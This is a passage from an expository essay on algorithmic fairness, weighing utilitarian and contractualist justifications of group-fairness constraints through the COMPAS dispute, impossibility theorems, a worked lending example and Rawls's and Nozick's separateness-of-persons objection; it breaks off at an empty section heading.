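# Can fairness constraints in machine learning be justified to each person they affect? Contractualist and utilitarian answers

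## Group-fairness constraints and the people they affect

A group-fairness constraint requires some statistic of a predictive system's decisions to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups such as races or sexes. Banks, employers and courts use predictive systems to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay or whether police will arrest a defendant again. The estimates come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Because the patterns often differ between groups, the decisions do too, and a constraint narrows the difference. But a constrained system can predict no better than an unconstrained one, and it usually predicts worse. The extra mistakes affect particular people, such as an applicant whom the bank turns away although she would have repaid.

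Moral philosophers disagree about what would justify the losses that fairness constraints impose. Utilitarians ask whether the total gains outweigh the total losses. Contractualists ask whether each person who bears a loss has sufficient reason to accept the rule that imposes it. These questions can have different answers, and the reasons depend on what the constraints require and whom they affect.

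### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most predictive systems give each person a score that estimates the probability of some outcome. A lender's score might put one applicant's chance of repaying at 90% and another's at 20%. The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. If the lender considers approving someone who defaults as bad as rejecting someone who would have repaid, the best threshold is 50%. It produces the fewest mistakes because the lender approves exactly those applicants who are more likely than not to repay.

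A false positive is a person who gets a positive prediction but lacks the predicted trait, which here means someone who receives a loan and defaults. A false negative is someone whom the lender refuses but who would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves, and the false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses. Total accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the true outcome, with each person's case counting equally.

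Which outcome counts as "positive" is a convention, and it affects which type of error harms the person being judged. In lending, the applicant's grievance is usually a false negative, which denies them a loan they would have repaid. In criminal justice, where "positive" means that the defendant will reoffend, a false positive may keep a harmless person in jail.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted trait. Base rates often differ between groups, sometimes because the groups' circumstances differ, for example in income, and sometimes because the records are distorted, as when police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct.

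### Four criteria

Y = 1 means that a person would repay, D = 1 means that the lender approves them, S is their score and G is their group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is then the share of group A whom the lender approves.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The criterion ignores who would repay. This makes it easy to check, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reports that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. But it also makes the criterion crude. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives an example from prisons: if men reoffend more, equal release rates could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out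 that a lender could meet the criterion by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Even a lender who knew exactly who would repay, and approved only those people, would violate the criterion whenever repayment rates differed between the groups.

Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare only people with the same true outcome. Equal true positive rates, which they call equal opportunity, means that those who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group:

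P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for those who would default, so that false positive rates match as well:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

A perfect predictor satisfies both. They are difficult to apply in practice because doing so requires knowing the true outcomes, and a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

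Calibration concerns the score instead of the decision. It requires that a given score mean the same probability of the outcome in every group, and in its strict form that the probability be the one the score states:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

If a calibrated score puts two applicants at 60%, the lender has no reason of prediction to treat them differently because of their group.

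All four criteria use only the group, the outcome and the score or decision. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that no test of this type can distinguish, because the joint statistics of these variables are identical in both. In one, the most accurate score draws on group membership itself. In the other, it draws only on something like income, which predicts repayment directly and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would judge the two situations differently.

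### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates became public in May 2016, when the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges in several states saw the scores when they set bail or passed sentence. Northpointe, which sold the tool, based the scores on 137 questions, none of them about race. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* nevertheless concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

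The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked criminal records for new offenses within two years. They counted every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (44.9%) had scored above "low", compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not (23.5%). The tool made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, rating 47.7% of those who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants who did.

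Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge, arguing that these statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates. The company preferred predictive parity, which is related to calibration and compares the share of people labeled high-risk in each group who go on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own counts, that share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A judge could therefore draw roughly the same inference from a high-risk label whatever the defendant's race.

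Both sets of figures were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they hang together. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of its high-risk members who reoffend, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. Then, as a matter of arithmetic,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. Its false positive rate would then be 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants, solely because the base rates differ.

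The gap affects individuals. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a court gives the maximum penalty to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' expected penalties then differ by the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the range between the minimum and maximum penalties. With ProPublica's rates, a Black defendant who would never have reoffended could expect a higher penalty than a white defendant who would never have reoffended, by about 21% of that range.

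Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% and 30%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's finding and the gap in base rates both remain. A deeper worry is that the records count arrests and charges, which depend on police as well as on offenders, and no correction of this kind removes that problem.

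### Why calibration and equalized odds conflict

Northpointe could not have fixed the problem with a better formula. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores of any kind, and the core of the proof is short. If a score is calibrated, then within each band the score equals the share of people who have the trait, so a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who lack the trait and y the average score of people who have it. Suppose that x and y are the same in both groups, which is a weaker demand than equalized odds at every threshold. Each group must then satisfy

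(1 − p)x + py = p, or equally (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

With two different values of p, both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who has the trait then gets a score of 1 and everyone who lacks it gets 0, which is perfect prediction. So one of the conditions fails unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately satisfying all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

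In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) extend the result to demographic parity. They show that when base rates differ, no score that is both informative and imperfect can satisfy any two of independence (the version of demographic parity for scores), equalized odds and calibration. They also prove that passing any finite list of such tests never certifies a system as fair, because some further test will show a disparity as long as the groups' data differ at all. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) describes four models that count as biased against Black people by most definitions, but some of them count as biased against white people by definitions that compare individuals with identical attributes.

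Mathematics can show which combinations of fairness criteria are impossible, but not which criterion, if any, is worth having. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike doesn't settle this either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that both sides in the COMPAS dispute could appeal to the maxim, since they disagreed about which similarities matter. Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) found "a subtle ethical question" to be central to the disagreement.

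### Two ways to judge the price

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. To assess a fairness constraint, a utilitarian adds up its effects on every applicant, the lender, and anyone else it affects. A statistic such as the true positive rate matters only through its effects on people, and a loss to one person is acceptable if it brings larger gains to others.

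The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism holds that an act is wrong if principles no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only objections from individuals count. A person's complaint is a reason for objecting to a rule based on how it affects that person, and contractualists compare complaints instead of adding them up. John Rawls, whose criticism of utilitarianism influenced this view, held that treating society's gains and losses as one big sum ignores the fact that they belong to different people.

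### A lending example

A hypothetical lender can show how the constraint affects individuals. A thousand people apply for loans, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The lender's score sorts them into high, middle and low bands. The score is calibrated, so the share of applicants in each band who would repay is the same for both groups: 90% in the high band, 60% in the middle band and 20% in the low band.

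| Band | Share who repay | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 400 | 360 | 40 | 36 |
| Middle | 60% | 200 | 120 | 60 | 36 |
| Low | 20% | 200 | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | | 800 | 520 | 200 | 92 |

The base rates are 65% in A and 46% in B, because half of B's applicants fall in the low band and only a quarter of A's do.

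Rule 1 is the most accurate rule available. The lender approves the high and middle bands and refuses the low band, regardless of group. It makes 208 errors, approving 148 borrowers who default and refusing 60 people who would have repaid. Of those 60, 40 belong to A and 20 to B. Because A has 520 repayers and B has only 92, the true positive rates are 92.3% in A and 78.3% in B. A person in B who would repay is nearly three times as likely to be refused as a person in A who would, although the lender treats any two people with the same score identically.

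Now suppose a regulator requires equal true positive rates. No single threshold meets this requirement unless the lender approves everyone or no one, so the lender has to treat the same score differently in the two groups. With only three bands, it also has to use a lottery at the margin. Hardt and colleagues do the same when fixed thresholds cannot reach the required rates.

Under Rule 2, the lender brings A down to B's level by refusing about 122 of the 200 people in A's middle band, chosen at random. Of these, 73 would have repaid and 49 would have defaulted, so errors rise by 24, to 232. Under Rule 3, the lender brings B up to A's level by approving about 65 of the 100 people in B's low band, also chosen at random. Of these, 13 repay and 52 default, so errors rise by 39, to 247.

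| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from Rule 1 | none | about 122 of A's middle band refused | about 65 of B's low band approved |
| Errors in 1,000 | 208 | 232 | 247 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 92.3% and 78.3% | 78.3% and 78.3% | 92.3% and 92.3% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 43% and 26% | 25% and 26% | 43% and 74% |
| Approval rate, A and B | 75% and 50% | 60% and 50% | 75% and 82% |

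The other rows of the table show how much the choice of statistic matters. Rule 2 happens to come very close to equalized odds. Rule 3 satisfies the regulator just as well, but under it a would-be defaulter in B is far more likely to get a loan than one in A. It also gives B the higher approval rate, although B has the lower base rate.

A mixture of Rules 2 and 3 would lower A's rate somewhat and raise B's somewhat, but no mixture makes fewer errors than Rule 2. Closing one percentage point of the gap by lowering A's rate adds about 1.7 errors, while closing it by raising B's rate adds about 2.8. People in A's middle band are only slightly more likely to repay than to default, so refusing them at random prevents almost as many defaults as it loses good loans. Most people in B's low band, however, would default. This ranking depends on counting both kinds of error equally. If turning away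 a person who would have repaid were a fifth worse than lending to one who defaults, Rule 3 would be the better way to comply, though Rule 1 would still be better than both.

A lender who cares about total accuracy and must meet the constraint will therefore choose Rule 2. In terms of access to loans, this is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off while no one gains. In A, 73 people who would have repaid lose their loans. In B, the lender still approves the same 100 people and refuses the same 100, including the 20 who would have repaid.

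## Utilitarian reasons for and against fairness constraints

A lender that maximises total accuracy treats refusing someone who would have repaid a loan as just as bad as approving someone who defaults. Utilitarians care about how much each mistake harms someone, so for them maximising accuracy is the right aim only if every error does equal harm.

### What each error costs

Suppose that an approved applicant who repays gains 1 unit of well-being, an approved applicant who defaults loses c units, and a refused applicant neither gains nor loses. Leave the lender's own interests aside for now. Let TP be the number of approved repayers, FP the number of approved defaulters and FN the number of refused repayers. The applicants' total well-being is then

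TP − c × FP = (everyone who would repay) − (FN + c × FP)

The number of people who would repay is fixed, so the rule that produces the most well-being is the one with the smallest FN + c × FP. If c = 1, this sum is the number of errors, so the most accurate rule also produces the most well-being. With any other c, a less accurate rule may produce more. A loan raises an applicant's expected well-being only if her chance of repaying is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1 and 67% when c = 2.

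In the lending example, Rule 3 adds 13 repaid loans and 52 defaults compared with Rule 1. This changes total well-being by 13 − 52c, so Rule 3 is better than Rule 1 only if c is below 1/4. Under Rule 2, 73 repayers lose one unit each and 49 people avoid a default. This changes total well-being by 49c − 73, so Rule 2 is better than Rule 1 only if c is above about 3/2. Between those values, Rule 1 is better than both.

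| Total well-being of applicants | c = 0.2 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 (most accurate) | 522 | 404 | 256 |
| Rule 2 (A brought down) | 459 | 380 | 280 |
| Rule 3 (B brought up) | 525 | 365 | 166 |
| Approve everyone | 534 | 224 | −164 |
| Approve only the high band | 387 | 352 | 308 |

The last two rows show that the constraint does not itself produce the benefit. When c is low enough for Rule 3 to beat Rule 1, even people in the low band can expect to benefit from a loan, and the lender should approve everyone, which happens to equalise the true positive rates. When c is high enough for Rule 2 to beat Rule 1, the lender should refuse the middle band in both groups, even though the true positive rates are then 69% in A and 39% in B, a wider gap than under Rule 1.

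*Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that a default makes the borrower poorer as well as costing the lender money, but that machine learning typically leaves out the borrower's loss. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model that includes this loss. They measured a policy's effect on a group by the average change in its members' credit scores, and said that a policy does "active harm" if the average falls. They proved that demographic parity and equal true positive rates can each raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In their model, a lender that maximises profit never does active harm, provided that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be worthwhile for the lender than for the borrower.

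In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a default lowered a borrower's score twice as much as a repayment raised it. If credit scores stood for well-being, c would be 2. Their concept fits the lending example used here, although they did not study it. Under Rule 1, 72 members of B repay and 28 default, for a net gain of 16 units. Under Rule 3, which was supposed to help B, about 85 repay and 80 default. The net loss is 75 units, so B is worse off than if the lender had refused all its members.

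This conclusion assumes that a refusal does the applicant no harm. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) reports a simulation in which repayment raises a score by 75 points, default lowers it by 150, and refusal lowers it by 50. Compared with being refused, a repayer gains 125 points and a defaulter loses 100, so c is only 0.8. At that value, neither Rule 2 nor Rule 3 would beat Rule 1.

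Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's accuracy can improve because borrowers are doing badly. They simulated an extreme case in which scores fall only after a default and never rise. When the lender approved more Black applicants, many defaulted and their scores dropped. The lender could correctly reject more of them the next time, which raised its accuracy.

The size of c is also partly a matter of choice. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) treats the severity of a decision's consequences, such as loan terms or sentence lengths, as something a designer can set. A lender that offered gentler terms after a default would lower c, which might make it worthwhile to lend to people it now has good reason to refuse.

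### Diabetes screening

In medical screening, missing a case can do far more harm than giving a needless test. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in an American health survey from their age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They drew on earlier research suggesting that screening typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. That threshold makes sense only if finding a case does about 66 times as much good as a needless test does harm. A rule that maximised accuracy would screen only people who were more likely than not to have diabetes, so it would exclude a patient with a 40% risk.

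With the 1.5% threshold, a clinic would screen 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. To equalise these rates at the overall level of 85%, it would have to screen White patients with a risk above about 1% and Asian patients only if their risk was above about 2.5%. White patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would then get a test expected to do them more harm than good, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a test expected to help them.

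Equalising the false negative rates has a similar effect. With the single threshold, the clinic misses 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients bring both rates to 0.7%, but again give some people in each group the wrong advice. The clinic can screen everyone who would benefit, so no one's expected gain makes up for these losses. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find it hard to see how the consequences could justify equal error rates here.

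### Extra weight for the worse-off group

Giving more weight to the well-being of group B, on the grounds that its members are worse off, cannot turn a loss from Rule 3 into a gain. Utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally, but suppose that a unit of well-being counts w times as much if it goes to a member of B. Rule 3 then changes the total by w × (13 − 52c), because the weight multiplies the harm of the defaults as well as the benefit of the repaid loans. If c is above 1/4, a larger w makes the loss bigger.

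The weight matters if the lender bears the cost of defaults. Suppose that a default costs the borrower nothing and costs the lender L, and ignore the interest the lender earns. The change is then 13w − 52L, and Rule 3 beats Rule 1 if w is greater than 4L. If L is 1/2, for example, gains to B have to count more than twice as much as losses to the lender. If the borrower loses c and the lender loses L, the condition becomes

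w × (1 − 4c) > 4L

c must still be below 1/4, and w must be larger the closer c is to 1/4. The lender's losses ultimately fall on people, such as shareholders and borrowers who pay higher interest, and some of them may belong to B.

Diminishing marginal utility gives utilitarians a reason to favour poorer people without giving anyone's well-being extra weight, because an extra dollar usually does less for someone who already has many. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, take this as a reason to direct efforts towards the worst off. The argument is simple when the benefit has no downside, as with a scholarship. With loans, diminishing marginal utility can also count against favouring poorer people, because losing a dollar hurts them more.

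Suppose that well-being is the logarithm of wealth, and that a loan brings 5 units of wealth if the borrower repays and costs her 5 if she defaults. Default hurts 1.29 times as much as repayment helps for someone with a wealth of 20, and 1.71 times as much for someone with a wealth of 10. The loan matters more to the poorer person, but she needs a 63% chance of repaying for it to be worth the risk, compared with 56% for the richer person.

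### Alpha fairness

Economists use social welfare functions to rank different ways of distributing well-being. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, took a well-known family of these functions, called alpha fairness, and asked when it would recommend parity between groups. If u_i is the utility of person i, social welfare is

W(u) = Σ u_i^(1 − α) / (1 − α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

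W(u) = Σ log u_i, for α = 1

When α = 0, the formula is the utilitarian sum. As α rises, the formula gives more weight to gains for people who have less, until in the limit only the worst-off person matters. Utilitarians can accept an α above 0 if u_i stands for something like income and the formula describes how much well-being people get from it. If u_i already measures well-being, only α = 0 is utilitarian.

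In Chen and colleagues' model, an institution has to select a fixed number of people. Person i has utility b_i if rejected and b_i + a_i if selected, so selecting her raises social welfare by

Δ_i = [(b_i + a_i)^(1 − α) − b_i^(1 − α)] / (1 − α)

or by log(b_i + a_i) − log b_i if α = 1. The best policy is to select the people with the largest Δ_i. Chen and colleagues assume that the protected group starts with lower utility and that the institution selects the people who would benefit most within each group first. They prove that demographic parity is optimal exactly when, at equal selection rates, the last person selected from each group adds the same amount to social welfare.

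In one of their scenarios, the benefit of selection is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 in the unprotected group and from 0.2 to 1 in the protected group. If the institution selects 60% of each group, the last person selected gains 0.9 in the unprotected group and 0.52 in the protected group. Maximising the plain sum of benefits would mean giving more places to the unprotected group. At α = 0.833, the smaller gain counts for just as much because it goes to someone who has less, so demographic parity is optimal. At α = 1, a common benchmark, the best policy typically selects a larger share of the protected group than of the unprotected one, so demographic parity often does too little for the protected group by that standard.

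The results differ when selection can harm people. In a scenario modelled on mortgages, where people who fail to repay can be evicted, the benefit in the protected group ranges from −0.5 to 1, so a third of the group would be better off rejected. If the institution selects 80% of all applicants, parity requires it to select some of these people, and no value of α makes that optimal. Rule 3 has the same problem when c is above 1/4.

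Requiring equal true positive rates is sometimes redundant in this model. If the institution selects exactly as many people as are qualified, the rates are equal only when it selects all the qualified people and no one else, which is also the most accurate policy. If there are fewer places than qualified people, equal true positive rates are usually optimal at a lower α than demographic parity is.

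### Rides to court

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' other example is a benefit that has little downside but is in limited supply. In the United States, a person who misses a court date usually faces an arrest warrant and may spend days or weeks in jail. A city could offer free rides to court, but in Boston, for instance, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more.

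The researchers simulated a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents who had upcoming court dates, and a budget of $10,000 for rides at $5 a mile. The policy that got the most people to court produced 730 additional appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally between the two groups produced 710 additional appearances, so 20 more people missed court.

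A utilitarian would accept fewer court appearances only if parity did enough good in some other way, for example because jail did more damage to the Black residents who would otherwise miss court. When the researchers asked 144 Americans which policy they preferred, only 19% chose the one with the most appearances, and the most popular choice was to divide the rides to match the city's population. For a utilitarian, these preferences matter only as evidence of what would make people better off, including whether they would trust a court system that divided the rides unequally.

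### The weights implied by a rule

It is also possible to start from a decision rule and work out whose well-being would have to count for how much to make it the best one. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, imagine a planner who distributes a limited good so as to maximise Σ w_i u_i, where w_i is the weight given to person i's utility. If m_i is how much person i would gain from a little more of the good, then at the best distribution

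w_i × m_i = w_j × m_j, for any two people i and j

If the planner has distributed a good optimally, moving some of it from one person to another cannot increase total weighted well-being. Each person's weight is therefore inversely proportional to m_i, the well-being that person would gain from a little more of the good. Hu and Chen conclude that, for any classifier that minimises prediction errors, some set of weights would lead the planner to make the same decisions. Suppose a lender gives two people the same amount of credit, although a little more would help one of them twice as much. The lender's decision is optimal only if that person's well-being counts half as much as the other's. A utilitarian would give them equal weights and lend more to the person who would benefit more.

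The result is weaker for yes-or-no decisions. Hu and Chen replace m_i with the whole gain from approval, but if w_i × m_i is the same for everyone, the planner has no reason to prefer one way of handing out the loans to any other. Many other sets of weights would also fit the lender's choice. Still, the argument shows that someone who minimises errors is not being neutral between people. (Hu and Chen also prove that tightening a fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off.)

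Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, interpret fairness constraints in a similar way. They show that a lender that maximises profit under demographic parity, exact or approximate, makes the same decisions as one that maximises

(1 − λ) × profit + λ × welfare

for some choice of welfare scores. In these scores, approving a member of the disadvantaged group never counts as a social loss, and approving a member of the advantaged group never counts as a social gain. The stricter the constraint, the larger λ is.

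The same approach works for Rule 2, although this calculation is not from Rolf and colleagues. Under Rule 1, the lender counts an approved repayer as +1 and an approved defaulter as −1. Rule 2 is optimal if the lender instead counts an approved repayer as 2/3 in A and about 2.9 in B. With these values, loans to A's middle band break even and loans to B's low band still aren't worthwhile. To accept them, a utilitarian would have to think that a repaid loan does more than four times as much good in B as in A. Even then, Rule 1 would be just as good as Rule 2, because loans to A's middle band only break even.

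### Biased records

All these calculations assume that the scores are accurate. If the records underestimate how likely members of a disadvantaged group are to repay, the lender approves too few of them, and Liu and colleagues show that fairness constraints then help the group in a wider range of cases. With c = 1, approving more people in B's low band would increase total well-being if more than half of them would repay. But the score puts their chance at 20%, so the records would have to be badly wrong for that many to repay.

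Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found this kind of bias in the diabetes data. When they trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, it underestimated the true risk in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, perhaps because they had less access to doctors. The researchers could correct for the bias because everyone in the survey had taken a blood test.

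When such a correction is possible, utilitarians should prefer it to a constraint. A constraint can raise the number of approvals in a group, but it doesn't identify which members have misleading records. Rule 3 picks people from B's low band at random, so it helps someone with a misleading record no more than someone who really is likely to default.

### Trust, incentives and stigma

Fairness constraints can also affect people indirectly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues worry that medical tools that use race could encourage the belief that races are inherently different, and that this could harm patients who already distrust the health system. They raise this as a reason to leave race out of the risk estimates. But if race is left out, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would get one they would be better off without.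 The same worry counts against many group-fairness constraints, since a lender that follows Rule 2 or Rule 3 openly treats two people with the same score differently because of their group.

Incentives may provide a stronger argument for constraints. If people expect employers to reject them because of their group, they have less reason to acquire qualifications, and the low expectations become self-fulfilling. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Hu and Chen in which demographic parity in a temporary labour market eventually leads to a fair outcome in the permanent one. In the lending simulations of *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off than at the start. Whether it did better than other policies depended on the task and the starting conditions.

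Valdrighi and colleagues found that even the lender can benefit. They used American credit data and assumed that a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying. When the lender gave some priority to reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group, the cut-off score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. The lender made some worse loans at first, but enough borrowers repaid and improved their scores that it lost less in the next round.

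When the aim was instead to shrink the gap between the groups, the lender also raised the cut-off for white applicants, and its later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness altogether. This suggests that any long-term benefits are more likely to come from helping the disadvantaged group than from holding the advantaged group back, as Rule 2 does. But the researchers assumed the effects of repayment, default and refusal, and real borrowers might respond differently.

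### Fairness constraints as a means

Card and Smith argue that standard fairness criteria cover only a small part of what matters to consequentialists (including utilitarians), who judge actions by their outcomes. The criteria leave out effects on people other than those being judged, such as their families and neighbours. They cover only the immediate results of a decision, and they treat one statistic, such as the gap in true positive rates, as all that matters morally. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that standard criteria match equality of utility between groups only under special assumptions, for example that a decision has the same effect on people regardless of their group.

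Card and Smith want researchers to study how a system affects whole communities over time, to ask people with different perspectives what they value, and to consider not using the system at all. They also hold that a policy needs an especially strong justification if it imposes a definite burden now for a possible benefit later. Rule 2 would be hard to justify by that standard, since 73 people in A would certainly lose their loans while any benefit to B would be speculative. Card and Smith admit that their approach is hard to apply, because no one can measure well-being precisely or predict all the effects of a policy.

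That difficulty is a reason to have simple rules. Rule consequentialists recommend following the set of rules that would have the best results overall, even when another action would do more good in a particular case. A regulator can check approval rates much more easily than a lender's estimates of its customers' well-being, and a lender that could make exceptions might make them whenever doing so was profitable. So a utilitarian might support a constraint even though it sometimes does harm.

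A utilitarian would have little reason to insist on exact equality. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) derives the best decision rules for every degree of fairness, from none to full parity, and she would stop increasing fairness where any more would do more harm than good. She might also prefer a different kind of rule, such as the one Liu and colleagues suggest, which would require lenders to improve the disadvantaged group's credit scores as much as possible within a fixed limit on lost profit. This would avoid loans likely to hurt the borrower.

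Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish between people who value fairness constraints for their own sake and people who, like utilitarians, value them only for their results. If a utilitarian supported equal true positive rates because the records underestimated group B, she would drop the requirement once the records were accurate, even if people in B who would repay were still nearly three times as likely to be refused.

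## The objection that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons

If a default lowers a borrower's well-being by twice as much as a repaid loan raises it, the applicants' total well-being is higher under Rule 2 than under Rule 1. Rule 2 spares 49 people in group A a default, but 73 others lose a loan they would have repaid. A utilitarian subtracts the losses of the 73 from the gains of the 49 and finds a net gain, but none of it goes to the 73.

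The separateness of persons is the fact that people live distinct lives, so one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. Since the 1970s, critics have argued that utilitarians fail to take this fact seriously.

### Rawls's argument

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, which first appeared in 1971, argued that utilitarians arrive at their view by treating a society as if it were one person. His argument has six steps:

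1. A person may rationally accept a loss now for the sake of a larger gain later, at least when her choice affects no one else.
2. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to society. They hold that a society may accept losses to some of its members for the sake of larger gains to others.
3. An imaginary spectator makes the extension seem natural. He is impartial and perfectly sympathetic, so he puts himself in each person's place in turn, feels everyone's pleasures and pains as his own, and approves most strongly of the arrangement with the greatest balance of pleasure.
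4. The spectator experiences all the gains and losses himself. In reality, they fall on different people.
5. The right principle for governing something depends on what kind of thing it is, and a society consists of distinct people with separate aims.
6. A principle that suits one person's choices may therefore be wrong for a society.

Rawls quotes a challenge from the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. If it is rational for me to endure pain at the dentist to avoid a toothache, why would it be irrational to make Jones suffer a similar pain so that Robinson avoids an equal toothache? Rawls would answer that I get both the pain and the relief, whereas Jones gets only the pain. Only the imaginary spectator experiences both Jones's pain and Robinson's relief. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "mistakes impersonality for impartiality". A judge can be impartial between Jones and Robinson without merging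 their interests, for example by applying principles that both would have accepted in advance.

Utilitarians can support firm rights on the grounds that societies which respect rights usually have more well-being. Rawls objects that these rights then depend on whether respecting them produces the most total well-being, and that in principle a greater good for many could justify taking away the liberty of a few.

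The argument from the spectator is narrower than it is often taken to be. Rawls calls this route to utilitarianism the most natural one, but not the only one. He also admits that the contrast between a person and a society does not prove that people choosing principles together would reject utilitarianism, and he argues for that separately. *Separateness of Persons*, an article in an online textbook on utilitarianism that Richard Yetter Chappell co-wrote, similarly argues that Rawls may have refuted one argument for utilitarianism without refuting utilitarianism itself. Critics still have to explain why trade-offs between lives should follow different rules from trade-offs within one life.

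In his opening chapter, *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls claims that each person has an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override, so larger advantages for many do not outweigh sacrifices that society imposes on a few. He acknowledges that he has no doubt put this too strongly.

### Nagel and Nozick

Rawls tests how much the argument depends on the spectator by using an idea he credits to Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A benevolent person knows that she is about to split into all the members of society, who will live separate lives and not share each other's memories or experiences. She would have good reason to choose the greatest total if she were going to live all these lives one after another, because she would then experience every gain and every loss, but she loses that reason if she is going to split. Rawls finds it unclear what she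 would choose instead, but he thinks maximising the sum would no longer be the natural choice.

The same thought experiment can be applied to loans, although neither philosopher did so. When a default means a loss of 2 units, someone who was going to live through all 1,000 applicants' lives would prefer Rule 2 to Rule 1. But someone who was going to split into the 1,000 applicants would know that 73 of her successors would lose a loan under Rule 2 and get nothing in return.

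The American philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 to the idea of an overall social good. People diet, save money and go to the dentist because they expect to benefit later. But a society consists only of individual people, and is not a further being that can make a sacrifice and later benefit from it. If a government uses one person to help others, the others benefit and he does not. "He does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice," Nozick wrote in a passage that *Separateness of Persons* quotes. He concluded that people have rights that no one may violate, even for a greater total good.

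Rawls thought that economic inequalities were just only if they helped the least advantaged, which can require heavy taxes on the rich. Nozick thought that taxing people to redistribute their income violated their rights. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces this disagreement to their different ideas about which features of persons matter morally. So the fact that people are separate does little on its own to settle what justice requires. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, goes further and argues that this fact raises questions about how to weigh people's interests without answering them.

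### Four claims with one name

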